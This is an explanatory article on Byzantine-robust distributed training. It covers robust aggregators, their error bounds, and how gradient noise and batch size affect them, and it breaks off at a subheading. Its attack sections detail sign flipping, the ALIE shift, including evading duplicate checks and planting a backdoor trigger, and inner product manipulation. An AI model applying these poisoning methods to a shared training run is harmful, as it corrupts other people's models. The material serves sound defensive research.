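# Variance reduction and large batches in Byzantine-robust distributed learning

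## Distributed training when some workers send false gradients

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how a group of computers can train one model together when some of them may send false information. Engineers split training across machines because a large model could take years to train on a single one. The machines may be in one data centre or belong to volunteers. They may also be phones or hospital servers whose owners keep their data to themselves and share only model updates, an arrangement called federated learning.

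When enough machines train a model together, something goes wrong on some of them: a process stalls, a chip miscalculates, a dataset has wrong labels, or someone tries to ruin the model. Computer scientists call such arbitrary faults Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. In that problem, generals must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

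False gradients are a practical concern in open training runs, where strangers supply the computation. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that untrusted peers trained over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone could join or leave the run. *Agora* (2026) reports a run in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, spent 40 days training an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Neither run follows the textbook scheme exactly, because Covenant's peers exchange heavily compressed updates at long intervals and Agora splits the model among the nodes.

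The usual defence is to replace the average of the workers' gradients with something closer to a median. This works well only when honest workers send nearly the same gradient, because otherwise a false gradient can pass for ordinary variation. Researchers have therefore studied ways to make honest workers' gradients more similar, such as larger batches, running averages, and variance reduction, which uses earlier gradients to cancel part of the randomness in new ones.

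### One round of training

The standard setup has one server and n workers. The server holds the model's parameters, a vector x of d numbers, where d can be in the billions. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a sample of data. The gradient of the loss is a vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

One round of distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD) goes as follows. The server sends x to every worker. Worker i picks b of its m local samples at random, computes the gradient on each, averages these b gradients into one vector gᵢ and sends it back. The server averages the n vectors and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction:

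x ← x − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

Here γ is the step size, and "stochastic" refers to the random choice of samples. Then the next round begins.

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter, and four of them send gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. If the fifth sends a false gradient of −4, the average is zero and the model doesn't change. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) use this cancelling message in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* to show how one attacker can stall training. If the fifth worker sends −9 instead, the average is −1, and the model takes a step of the same size as the honest gradients would produce, but in the opposite direction.

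Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that a single worker can make any weighted average with non-zero weights equal any vector U it chooses. For the plain average of n workers' messages, it sends n·U minus the sum of the other messages. Giving that worker a weight of zero would prevent this, but requires already knowing which worker is sending false gradients.

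### Who may send what

A Byzantine worker is a participant that may send any message, through malice or malfunction. The theory assumes that it can see the honest messages before choosing its own, knows the server's rule, and can collude with other Byzantine workers. An honest worker follows the training procedure, but its gradients are still noisy because it draws its samples at random. The number of Byzantine workers is f, and their share is δ = f/n. The server is reliable but does not know which workers are Byzantine.

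The theory also usually assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) note in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that attackers could violate this assumption by posing as other workers, or as several workers at once. They suggest registering all participants beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with a training run that anyone may join.

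An aggregation rule can guarantee a correct result only if fewer than half the workers are Byzantine (f < n/2, where f of the n workers are Byzantine). Suppose five of ten workers send +1, the other five send −1, and only one group is honest. The correct answer is the value the honest group sent, but the ten numbers are the same whichever group that is, so no function of them can be right in both cases.

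Below that limit, a robust aggregator can replace the average. This is a rule whose output stays near the mean of the honest messages despite a minority of false ones. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- The geometric median is the point whose distances to all n messages have the smallest sum.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each of the d coordinates separately.
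- Krum picks the single message that lies closest to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, measured by the sum of squared distances.
- Centered clipping starts from a guess, such as the previous round's output, shortens each message's deviation from it to at most a fixed radius, and adds the average of the shortened deviations to the guess.

In the example with the −9, both medians and Krum return 1.0, which is also the honest mean. A competent attacker would send a less conspicuous value.

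### The robustness coefficient

How far can a less conspicuous attacker push the output? The distance between the aggregator's output and the mean of the honest messages is the aggregation error. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, bound it with one number, κ. An aggregator A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any subset S of n − f of them,

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

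where ḡ is the mean of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. In words, the squared aggregation error is at most κ times the mean squared spread of the honest messages. The condition covers every subset because any n − f of the workers might be the honest ones. If the honest messages all coincide, the right-hand side is zero and the aggregator must return exactly the right answer. So there are two ways to reduce the error: find a rule with a smaller κ, or shrink the spread.

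Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, if ten workers send eight zeros and two ones, with f = 2, the eight that sent zero might be the honest ones. Their spread would then be zero, so the rule must output 0. But two of the zeros might instead be false, which would make the honest messages six zeros and two ones. Their mean is 0.25, so the squared error of the output is 0.0625, and their mean squared spread is 0.1875. The ratio of error to spread is 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f). This limit rises quickly as f approaches half of n. With 25 workers, it is 1/3 for five Byzantine workers and 12 for twelve.

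A fifth rule, trimmed mean, drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Allouah and colleagues proved the following bounds for common rules, where r = f/(n − 2f).

| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ | Value for n = 25, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 |
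| Limit for any rule | r | 0.33 |

These are proven upper bounds, and the true values may be lower. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define the exact coefficient of a rule as the largest ratio, over all possible inputs, of squared error to spread. For Krum, a rule from 2017, their bounds place the coefficient between 1.5 and 7.8 with 25 workers and five Byzantine ones.

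When Byzantine workers are rare, r is close to zero and so is the trimmed mean's coefficient in the table. The coefficients of both medians and Krum, however, never fall below 1/3 as long as there is at least one Byzantine worker. For example, if the honest workers split evenly between −1 and +1, their mean is 0, but a single Byzantine worker sending +1 moves the median to +1. Two methods repair this by averaging messages before they are aggregated. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes averaging messages in random groups, and Allouah and colleagues average each message with its nearest neighbours.

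In practice nobody knows f, so the operator has to guess a value f̂. Guessing too high is safe, but according to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), it raises the limit on κ to f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, a guess of ten raises the limit from 1/3 to 1.

Several papers use an older definition, the (δ, c)-robust aggregator. It requires the expected squared aggregation error to be at most c·δ·ρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages. The bucketing paper also requires that the rule not take ρ² as an input, because ρ² changes during training while δ does not. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, average the distance over all honest pairs and write the bound as σ², which readers may mistake for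 gradient noise.

Allouah and colleagues showed that a κ-robust rule satisfies the older definition with c = κ/(2δ), so one can replace cδ with κ/2 in theorems that use that definition. The factor of 2 arises because the average squared distance between two honest messages, counting each message's zero distance to itself, is twice their average squared distance from their mean.

These constants alone are a poor basis for choosing a rule. For centered clipping, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a guarantee with c = 4000 for δ up to 0.1, without trying to optimise the constant. Taken literally, that guarantee is nearly useless, but in their image classification experiments centered clipping performed best against almost every attack.

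### Noise and heterogeneity

The spread of the honest messages has two sources, and the remedies act on them very differently.

Gradient noise, σ², is the variance of a worker's one-sample gradient around its full gradient, which is the average over all m of its local samples. Suppose every honest worker holds the same four samples, whose gradients at the current x are −1, 1, 3 and 5. The full gradient is 2, and the mean squared distance from it is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4, so σ² = 5. If each worker draws one sample at random, one honest worker may send −1 and another 5 in the same round, although they hold identical data.

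Heterogeneity, ζ² (G² in some papers), is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' full gradients and their common mean. Suppose there are three honest workers, and all of Ana's samples have gradient 0, all of Ben's have 2 and all of Chloe's have 4. Then σ² = 0, because each worker gets the same gradient whichever sample they draw. But the full gradients have mean 2, so ζ² = (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. Larger batches do not reduce ζ², since Ana sends 0 even when she averages over her whole dataset.

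When workers draw their samples independently, the expected spread of one-sample gradients is at most σ² + ζ², so the expected squared aggregation error is at most κ(σ² + ζ²). Wu and colleagues proved a bound of this form for the geometric median, measuring the error from the true mean gradient and calling the two terms inner and outer variation. Their constant, ((2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))², equals the table's 4(1 + r)². Larger batches, momentum and variance reduction all reduce σ² but not ζ², so part of the error remains however much the noise is reduced.

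The size of ζ² depends on who takes part. Phones hold whatever their owners typed, so their data differ. In volunteer projects, every participant can have access to the entire dataset, so Gorbunov and colleagues consider ζ² = 0 realistic. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that a fixed bound on ζ² is a strong assumption that fails even for simple least-squares regression. They let the permitted disagreement between workers grow with the size of the overall gradient.

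### Fixed datasets and streams

Whether a worker can bring σ² down to zero depends on where its samples come from. In a finite-sum problem, worker i has a fixed dataset and its loss is an average over m samples:

Fᵢ(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ ℓ(x; sample j)

A worker can compute its full gradient at any time with m gradient evaluations. It can also revisit a sample and compare the new gradient with the old one. SAGA, the variance-reduction method that Wu and colleagues adapted, relies on revisiting samples in this way.

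In a streaming problem, the loss is an expectation over an endless supply of fresh samples, Fᵢ(x) = E[ℓ(x; ξ)], where ξ is a random sample. The full gradient can only be estimated, with more samples giving a better estimate, and no sample is used twice. A run that passes over a finite corpus once is in effect a streaming problem. Gorbunov and colleagues use "dataset streaming" differently, to mean sending volunteers pieces of a fixed dataset just in time, and the problem they solve is a finite sum.

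### What counts as success

The goal is to minimise F, the average loss of the honest workers only. The provable guarantees about F depend on its shape.

Almost every result assumes smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved, ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. The gradient at x therefore approximates the gradient a short step away, and L determines how short the step must be.

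Strong convexity is a much more demanding assumption. The loss must be a bowl that curves upward everywhere by at least some amount μ > 0, so it has exactly one minimum. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters qualifies, and neural networks in general do not. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition keeps the useful part of the bowl:

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − F*)

where F* is the lowest possible loss. Wherever the loss is well above its minimum, the slope must be steep, so descent cannot get stuck at a bad flat spot. Every strongly convex function satisfies the condition, but some functions that are not convex satisfy it too. Under either assumption a theorem can promise that F(x) itself comes close to F*.

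Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex loss is computationally intractable, so these papers guarantee only that the method finds a point x where the expected value of ‖∇F(x)‖² is at most a target ε. The loss is nearly flat at such a point, which may be a good minimum, a poor one or a saddle. Convergence in this sense therefore does not guarantee a good model. Under the PL condition, a squared gradient norm of ε also puts the loss within ε/(2μ) of its minimum. Gorbunov and colleagues write ε² for the target that Karimireddy and colleagues call ε, so a complexity of 1/ε⁴ in the first notation is 1/ε² in the second.

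Attackers add a further term to these guarantees. For robust SGD without momentum, with a smooth non-convex loss and bounded ζ², the results that Ruan and colleagues compile and extend bound the average squared gradient norm over T rounds by a term of order 1/√T plus a term of order κ(σ² + ζ²). More rounds shrink the first term but not the second, which is the error floor, the error that remains however long training runs.

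## How gradient noise gives attackers room to act

The part of the error floor that comes from gradient noise, κσ², follows from a short argument:

1. Honest gradients scatter, because workers draw different samples.
2. A false gradient that lies within the scatter looks like an honest one, so no aggregator can reliably exclude it.
3. The aggregation error therefore grows with the scatter.
4. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches a solution. If the noise stays at a fixed level, the error eventually outweighs the gradient, and training stalls.

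The argument is easiest to examine when every worker holds the same data, because then ζ² = 0 and honest workers' gradients differ only because of noise.

### Why no aggregator can remove a modest error

Suppose 100 workers each send the server one number, and up to 16 of them may be Byzantine. The server receives 92 zeros and eight values of 2.5. If all the workers are honest, and 2.5 is a genuine value that a random draw of samples produces 8% of the time, the correct mean is 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2. If the eight workers that sent 2.5 are Byzantine and every honest worker sent 0, the correct mean is 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.1 in one of them.

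This is a special case of a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues. If the expected squared distance between two honest messages can be as large as ρ², the two right answers can lie ρ√δ/2 apart. Every aggregator then has a squared error of order δρ² in at least one of the two cases. This limit does not depend on the number of workers, so adding workers helps only if it lowers the Byzantine share δ.

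The attacker leeway is the largest aggregation error that Byzantine workers can cause for a given aggregator and a given spread of honest messages. As proved above, it cannot be zero while honest messages differ. Wu and colleagues bound it from above for the geometric median. When ζ² = 0, the expected squared distance between the geometric median and the true gradient is at most C²σ², with C = (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ). To prove this, we place the origin at the true gradient and let z be the geometric median.

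- By definition, z has the smallest possible sum of distances to the messages, so that sum is at most the sum of the messages' distances to the origin.
- By the triangle inequality, an honest message g lies at least ‖z‖ − ‖g‖ from z, and a Byzantine message g lies at least ‖g‖ − ‖z‖ from it.
- Adding these up, the lengths of the Byzantine messages appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is (n − 2f)‖z‖ ≤ 2 Σ‖g‖, where the sum runs over the honest messages only.

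Dividing by n − 2f shows that ‖z‖ is at most C times the average length of the honest messages, which here is their average distance from the true gradient. The Byzantine lengths cancel, so the bound depends only on the honest messages, and an attacker cannot raise it by sending an enormous vector.

If one worker in six is Byzantine, C is 2.5. With σ² = 100, honest gradients typically lie a distance of 10 from the true gradient, and the geometric median may lie up to 2.5 × 10 = 25 from it. If 40% of workers are Byzantine, C rises to 6, and it grows without limit as the Byzantine share approaches one half.

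### When a step still goes downhill

An error of 25 does little harm if the true gradient has length 1,000. What matters is whether the server's step still lowers the loss. For a short step of size γ along the aggregator's output A, the loss changes by −γ⟨∇F(x), A⟩ plus a term of order γ². The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. Now write A as the true gradient plus an error e:

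⟨∇F(x), A⟩ = ‖∇F(x)‖² + ⟨∇F(x), e⟩ ≥ ‖∇F(x)‖ · (‖∇F(x)‖ − ‖e‖)

The right-hand side is positive whenever the error is shorter than the gradient.

The error has two parts. One is the random error of the honest mean, which averages out to zero over many draws. The other is the aggregation error, which attackers can aim. If each honest worker averages b independent samples, its variance falls from σ² to σ²/b, and the expected squared aggregation error is at most κσ²/b. So a sufficiently short step goes downhill on average if

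κσ²/b < ‖∇F(x)‖²

The same comparison appears in a descent inequality that Karimireddy and colleagues use in their proofs. For step sizes γ up to 1/L, one step lowers the loss by at least (γ/2)(‖∇F(x)‖² − ‖A − ∇F(x)‖²).

Take twelve workers, two of them Byzantine, and σ² = 100. The lowest κ that any rule can have is then 2/(12 − 4) = 0.25, so κσ² = 25. At a gradient norm of 10, one sample per worker is enough. At a norm of 1, the batch must exceed 25, and at a norm of 0.1 it must exceed 2,500. Real aggregators have weaker guarantees, and the required batches grow in proportion to κ:

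| Aggregator | Proven κ | Batch must exceed, at gradient norm 1 | Batch must exceed, at gradient norm 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.875 | 187.5 | 18,750 |
| Geometric median | 6.25 | 625 | 62,500 |

The last two rows use upper bounds for κ, so smaller batches may suffice in practice. But in every row, a tenfold fall in the gradient norm multiplies the required batch size by 100. With a fixed batch of 100 and the best possible κ, the guarantee holds only until the gradient norm falls to 0.5. Below that, attackers may be able to cancel or reverse the step.

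Ordinary SGD also has persistent gradient noise, but the operator can average it out by shrinking the step size. This does not work against attackers, who can push in the same direction every round. In the convergence bound of Ruan and colleagues, the ordinary noise term is proportional to γσ²/(n − f) and vanishes with the step size, but the floor of order κσ² does not depend on the step size. For strongly convex losses and a constant step size, Wu and colleagues proved that robust SGD with the geometric median ends up within an expected squared distance of 4C²σ²/μ² from the minimum, which is 25σ²/μ² when one worker in six is Byzantine.

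Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2023) found the same contrast with a different aggregator, comparative elimination, in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD Under 2f-Redundancy*. They assumed that the data overlap enough for any n − 2f honest workers to lead to the same minimum. With exact gradients, their method converges to that minimum despite a limited share of Byzantine workers. With stochastic gradients, an error remains that is proportional to the noise variance and to the Byzantine share.

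### Noise in models with many parameters

The noise variance σ² is a sum over all d coordinates of the gradient, so it can be large even when the noise in each coordinate is small. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, a model with a million parameters has σ² = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. The squared norm of the true gradient is also a sum over coordinates, so a larger model is not automatically more vulnerable, but it is when the true gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates and the noise affects all of them. In the convergence bound of *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020), the term due to Byzantine workers is proportional to σ²d/b, so the dimension also enters as a separate factor.

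High dimension also weakens rules that compare whole vectors, such as Krum. *Cronus* (2019) describes an attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues that exploits this. Small disagreements in every coordinate add up to a large distance between honest gradients, and an attacker can put that whole distance into one coordinate. In the million-parameter example, honest gradients typically lie 10 from their mean. A message that equals the honest mean except for an error of 10 in one coordinate is no farther from that mean, yet the error is a thousand times the coordinate's standard deviation. Rules that treat each coordinate separately, such as trimmed mean, easily discard such an error, but they are much less effective against small errors in every coordinate.

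### Attacks that hide in the scatter

Sign flipping is the crudest attack in common use. In the version that Ruan and colleagues tested, a Byzantine worker computes a gradient as an honest worker would and sends its negative. In Wu and colleagues' version, attackers send the honest mean multiplied by −3. As long as the true gradient is large compared with the noise, these messages form a separate group on the opposite side of zero from the honest gradients, and a robust aggregator limits their effect.

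Two subtler attacks have become standard tests. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes both as attacks in which every Byzantine worker sends an estimate of the true gradient plus a multiple of an attack vector. The two attacks use different vectors.

#### A little is enough

In the *A Little Is Enough* attack (ALIE), every attacker sends the honest mean minus z standard deviations in each coordinate, where z is a small number. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) choose z so that a few honest workers are probably even farther from the mean.

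Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. If two honest workers lie beyond the attackers in some coordinate, these 26 workers are a majority, and the median falls on or beyond the attackers' value. Baruch and colleagues place the attackers z standard deviations from the mean. They choose z so that (50 − 2)/50 = 96% of a normal distribution lies below it, which gives z = 1.75. This is slightly too large, because only 26 workers are honest, and on average only about one of 26 normal values lies beyond 1.75. For two of 26, z should be about 1.4. In their experiments they used at most 1.5, to leave room for errors in the estimates.

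The same message works against Krum. A vector that is off by one standard deviation in every coordinate lies as far from the honest mean as a typical honest gradient. The attackers' identical copies count as neighbours at distance zero, which gives the false vector a better score than the honest ones. Attackers can add a little random noise to each copy so that a server checking for identical messages won't find them.

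Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by these fractions of its original value:

| Aggregator | Fall in accuracy |
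|---|---|
| Krum | 66% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Plain average | 28% |

The undefended average did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the workers are off by one standard deviation, the average is off by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum may select one of the false vectors and take on the full shift. But an operator cannot rely on averaging, since a single enormous gradient can ruin the result.

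In a further test, Baruch and colleagues shifted all workers' parameters by one standard deviation, with no defence in place. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST, an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, and from 59.6% to 20.9% on the harder CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that workers quickly agree on the right direction for an easy task but disagree more on a harder one, which makes one standard deviation a larger error.

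Attackers can also use their leeway to install a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, instead of ruining the model. Baruch and colleagues searched for parameters that would do this within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Their trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, meant to make the model output a fixed class. With 24% of workers Byzantine and a trimmed mean as defence, the CIFAR-10 model output that class on 81% of images with the square. Its accuracy on normal images fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%. Guarantees about the average loss do little to rule out such an attack, because the loss on ordinary data barely changes.

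#### Inner product manipulation

In an inner product manipulation (IPM) attack, the attackers send −ε times the mean of the honest gradients, for some positive ε. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, observed that earlier guarantees bounded only the distance between the aggregator's output and the true gradient. When the true gradient is shorter than that bound, the output can point against the gradient and move the update uphill without violating the guarantee.

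The best ε depends on the aggregator. A large ε works against the median. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. Krum would discard values that far from the rest, so against Krum the attackers send values close to the honest ones. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers each send −0.1. The sum of squared distances to the four nearest neighbours is 0.0244 for −0.1 and at least 0.0304 for every honest value, so Krum outputs −0.1.

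The attack on the median gets easier as training progresses. With 13 honest and 12 Byzantine workers, attackers can place all their values below the honest ones, which makes the median the smallest honest value. If the noise is normally distributed, this value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the true gradient. In any coordinate where the true gradient is positive but smaller than 1.67 standard deviations, the median therefore has the wrong sign on average. Near a solution, every positive coordinate of the gradient is this small. Where the gradient is negative, attackers get the same effect by placing their values above the honest ones.

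Xie and colleagues confirmed both patterns on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. With 11 Byzantine workers, Krum failed for small ε, including ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. These Byzantine shares are close to the limit of one half and much larger than those in the ALIE experiments.

When gradients are noisy enough, even sign-flipped ones are hard to distinguish from honest ones. Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with 50 honest and 20 sign-flipping workers, using the geometric median to aggregate gradients. When each worker drew one sample per round, accuracy ended at 0.03%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the attackers had probably pushed the model toward higher loss. With batches of 50, accuracy was 90.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the runs used different step sizes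 and the second processed fifty times as many samples.

### A floor that memoryless methods cannot avoid

The bounds so far limit how much harm attackers can do. Two lower bounds address whether a better analysis or a better rule could remove the error floor.

Karimireddy and colleagues considered permutation-invariant methods, whose result stays the same if the server shuffles the workers' messages within each round. SGD with a median, a trimmed mean or Krum is of this kind, because it uses only the current round's messages and ignores who sent them. For any such method, they constructed two problems that it cannot tell apart:

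- In the first problem all workers are honest. A worker usually computes the gradient μx, but with a small probability p = δ/6 it computes μx − σ/√p. The average gradient is μx − σ√p, so the minimum is at x = σ√p/μ.
- In the second problem every honest gradient is exactly μx, and the minimum is at x = 0. In each round Byzantine workers imitate the rare gradients of the first problem, in the numbers in which they would occur there.

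With probability at least one half, the messages in the two problems are identical in every round, apart from their order. The method must therefore miss one of the two minima, and its expected loss stays above the lowest possible value by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long it runs.

The two problems differ only in who sends the rare gradients. In the first, different workers send them from round to round, and in the second, the same few workers can always send them. A method that uses each worker's past messages can exploit this difference, so the bound does not apply to such methods. If attackers could take over different workers in each round, the difference would disappear and the bound would hold for every method. For 10,000 rounds, the proof also requires at least 41 Byzantine workers, so it does not strictly cover runs with 12 or 25 workers.

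Ruan and colleagues proved a lower bound that contains κ instead of δ. In its simplest form, two honest workers minimise μx²/2, and each adds +σ or −σ to its gradient at random. The aggregator outputs the mean of the two gradients minus √κ times their standard deviation, which is the largest error that κ-robustness permits. The standard deviation is σ when the workers' noise has opposite signs, which happens half the time, and zero otherwise. The average output is therefore μx − √κσ/2, and training settles where the true gradient is √κσ/2 instead of zero. With κ = 0.25 and σ² = 100, the gradient norm there is 2.5. The downhill condition with a batch of one guarantees progress only down to a norm of 5, twice the norm at which training settles with this aggregator.

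This shows that robust SGD without momentum has an unavoidable floor of order κσ² if κ is all one knows about the aggregator. But the proof uses an artificial aggregator that introduces the error itself, without any Byzantine workers. A specific rule such as trimmed mean could have a lower floor than its κ suggests, though no memoryless rule can get below the δσ²/μ lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues when there are enough workers. Ruan and colleagues also proved that momentum removes the noise term from the floor.

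### Where the argument is weaker

Attackers have little room to act when the noise is small compared with the gradient, and early proofs assumed that it is. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) gives the usual condition: the standard deviation of the honest gradients must be smaller than the norm of the true gradient times a constant that depends on the aggregator, n and f. This condition has the same form as the downhill condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still work when it isn't met.

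A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (ALIE) asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, since it showed that defences fail outside their own working hypothesis. The objection is logically fair. But as Xie and colleagues note, the gradient approaches zero near a solution, so the hypothesis must eventually fail during training unless the noise disappears too. There is also evidence that the noise is large in practice. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports gradient variance in its neural network experiments high enough to give an ALIE-type attack a substantial shift.

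An operator can check the condition by measuring honest gradients in a trial run without attackers. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) did this for several batch sizes and compared the results with two aggregators' limits, which become stricter as f grows. But the measurements covered only the first 100 steps of training, when gradients tend to be large and the condition is easiest to meet.

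The noise disappears by itself in only one case, when a model fits every training sample perfectly. Each sample's gradient is then zero at the solution, and so is σ². Very large models can come close to this on a fixed dataset. The floor then shrinks along with the gradient, and whether attackers can still stall training on the way depends on how quickly the noise falls. If a model cannot fit all its data because labels conflict or samples keep arriving, the noise remains.

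The theory assumes that attackers see the honest gradients. Real attackers may not, but ALIE does not require it. In Baruch and colleagues' version, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation using only their own workers' data. If all workers draw from the same data, the average of twelve gradients differs from the true mean by about 0.29 standard deviations per coordinate, which is small compared with a shift of 1 or 1.5. A lone attacker could average several gradients computed from its own samples.

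The attackers also don't need to know the aggregator, since Baruch and colleagues used the same shift against every aggregator they tested. Knowing it does help, however. In Ruan and colleagues' version of ALIE, the attackers try six shifts between −2 and 2 standard deviations each round and send the one that moves the aggregator's output farthest from the honest mean. Keeping the honest gradients or the defence secret can therefore make an attack less precise, but it doesn't remove the scatter in the honest gradients that hides the attack.

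## Larger local batches

The simplest way to reduce the variance among honest workers' gradients is for each honest worker to average over more samples before sending its gradient. This requires no new aggregator and no memory of earlier rounds, but it takes more computation. A worker that averages over 512 samples computes 512 per-sample gradients per round instead of one. If total computation is fixed, larger batches therefore mean fewer model updates.

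### Why averaging divides the noise by b

Suppose a worker draws b samples independently. Let e₁, …, e_b be the deviations of their gradients from the worker's full gradient. Each deviation is zero on average and has an expected squared length of σ². The batch gradient is off by the mean of these deviations, and its expected squared error is

E‖(e₁ + … + e_b)/b‖² = (1/b²) · (E‖e₁‖² + … + E‖e_b‖²) = σ²/b

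The products between different deviations drop out because independent errors point in unrelated directions and cancel on average.

Multiplying the local batch size b by some factor divides both the variance of honest gradients and the bound on the squared aggregation error by that factor. Distances between honest gradients shrink more slowly, with the square root of b. Going from 32 to 512 samples divides the variance by 16 and the typical distance by 4. An attacker who uses ALIE and stays within 1.5 standard deviations of the honest mean can then shift the result only a quarter as far.

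With a fixed dataset, the noise falls even faster if the worker never draws the same sample twice in a batch. The variance is then (σ²/b) · (m − b)/(m − 1), which reaches zero when the batch covers all m local samples. If a worker's four samples have gradients −1, 1, 3 and 5, then σ² is 5. A batch of two independent draws has a variance of 2.5, a batch of two different samples has 1.67, and a batch of all four has 0.

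Honest workers' gradients may differ even when each worker uses all of its local data. If an operator splits one dataset at random among the workers, each worker's full gradient is an average over m randomly chosen samples. These full gradients differ with a variance of about σ²/m, where σ² now measures the noise across the whole dataset. This remaining variance counts as heterogeneity, and increasing the batch size cannot remove it.

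*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) tests batches as large as a worker's entire dataset. The experiments split CIFAR-10 randomly among workers, used ALIE attacks, and raised the batch size from 64 to 2,500, the size of each worker's dataset. Several rules, including trimmed mean and centered clipping, became more robust as the batch grew. But at 2,500, only ClippedClustering, which clips messages and groups them into clusters, reached acceptable accuracy. One likely reason the other rules fell short is that the workers' datasets still differed.

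### The best batch for a fixed budget

How large should the batch be if computation is limited? Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, answered this for workers that all draw from the same data. They started from a convergence bound by Karimireddy and colleagues for robust SGD with momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its past gradients. After T rounds with batch size b, the average squared gradient norm is at most

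16 · √(σ²(1 + cδn)/(Tbn)) · (√(10LF₀) + √(3cδσ²/b)) + 32LF₀/T + 20σ²(1 + cδn)/(Tbn)

Here F₀ is an upper bound on the difference between the initial loss and its minimum, L is the smoothness constant, and c is the constant of a (δ, c)-robust aggregator.

Now fix N, the total number of gradient evaluations by honest workers. There are n(1 − δ) honest workers, so N = Tbn(1 − δ), and the number of rounds is T = N/(bn(1 − δ)). Substituting this for T turns the bound into a function of b alone:

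U(b) = A₁ + A₂/√b + A₃b

A₂ = 16σ² · √(3cδ(1 + cδn)(1 − δ)/N)

A₃ = 32LF₀n(1 − δ)/N

The three parts behave differently as b grows:

- A₁ collects the terms in which T and b appear only as the product Tb. Splitting the same N samples into many small batches or a few large ones makes no difference to it.
- A₂/√b is zero unless there are Byzantine workers. Doubling b halves the noise variance in this term, but it also halves the number of rounds, which raises the term by a factor of √2. The net effect is a fall by a factor of √2.
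- A₃b is the price of making fewer updates.

The sum is smallest where its derivative, A₃ − A₂/(2b^(3/2)), equals zero. This gives b* = (A₂/(2A₃))^(2/3), or written out:

b* = [ 3σ⁴N/(16L²F₀²n²) · cδ(1 + cδn)/(1 − δ) ]^(1/3)

Only the second fraction depends on the Byzantine share δ. Its numerator grows with δ and its denominator shrinks, so b* rises with δ. More attackers make noise more harmful, so it is worth giving up some updates to reduce it. The best batch size also grows with the noise and with the cube root of the budget, so eight times as much computation doubles it.

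Without attackers, A₂ is zero and the bound is lowest for the smallest possible batch. Yang and colleagues warn against taking this as practical advice, because tiny batches require many communication rounds and leave GPUs underused.

#### From one attacker to three

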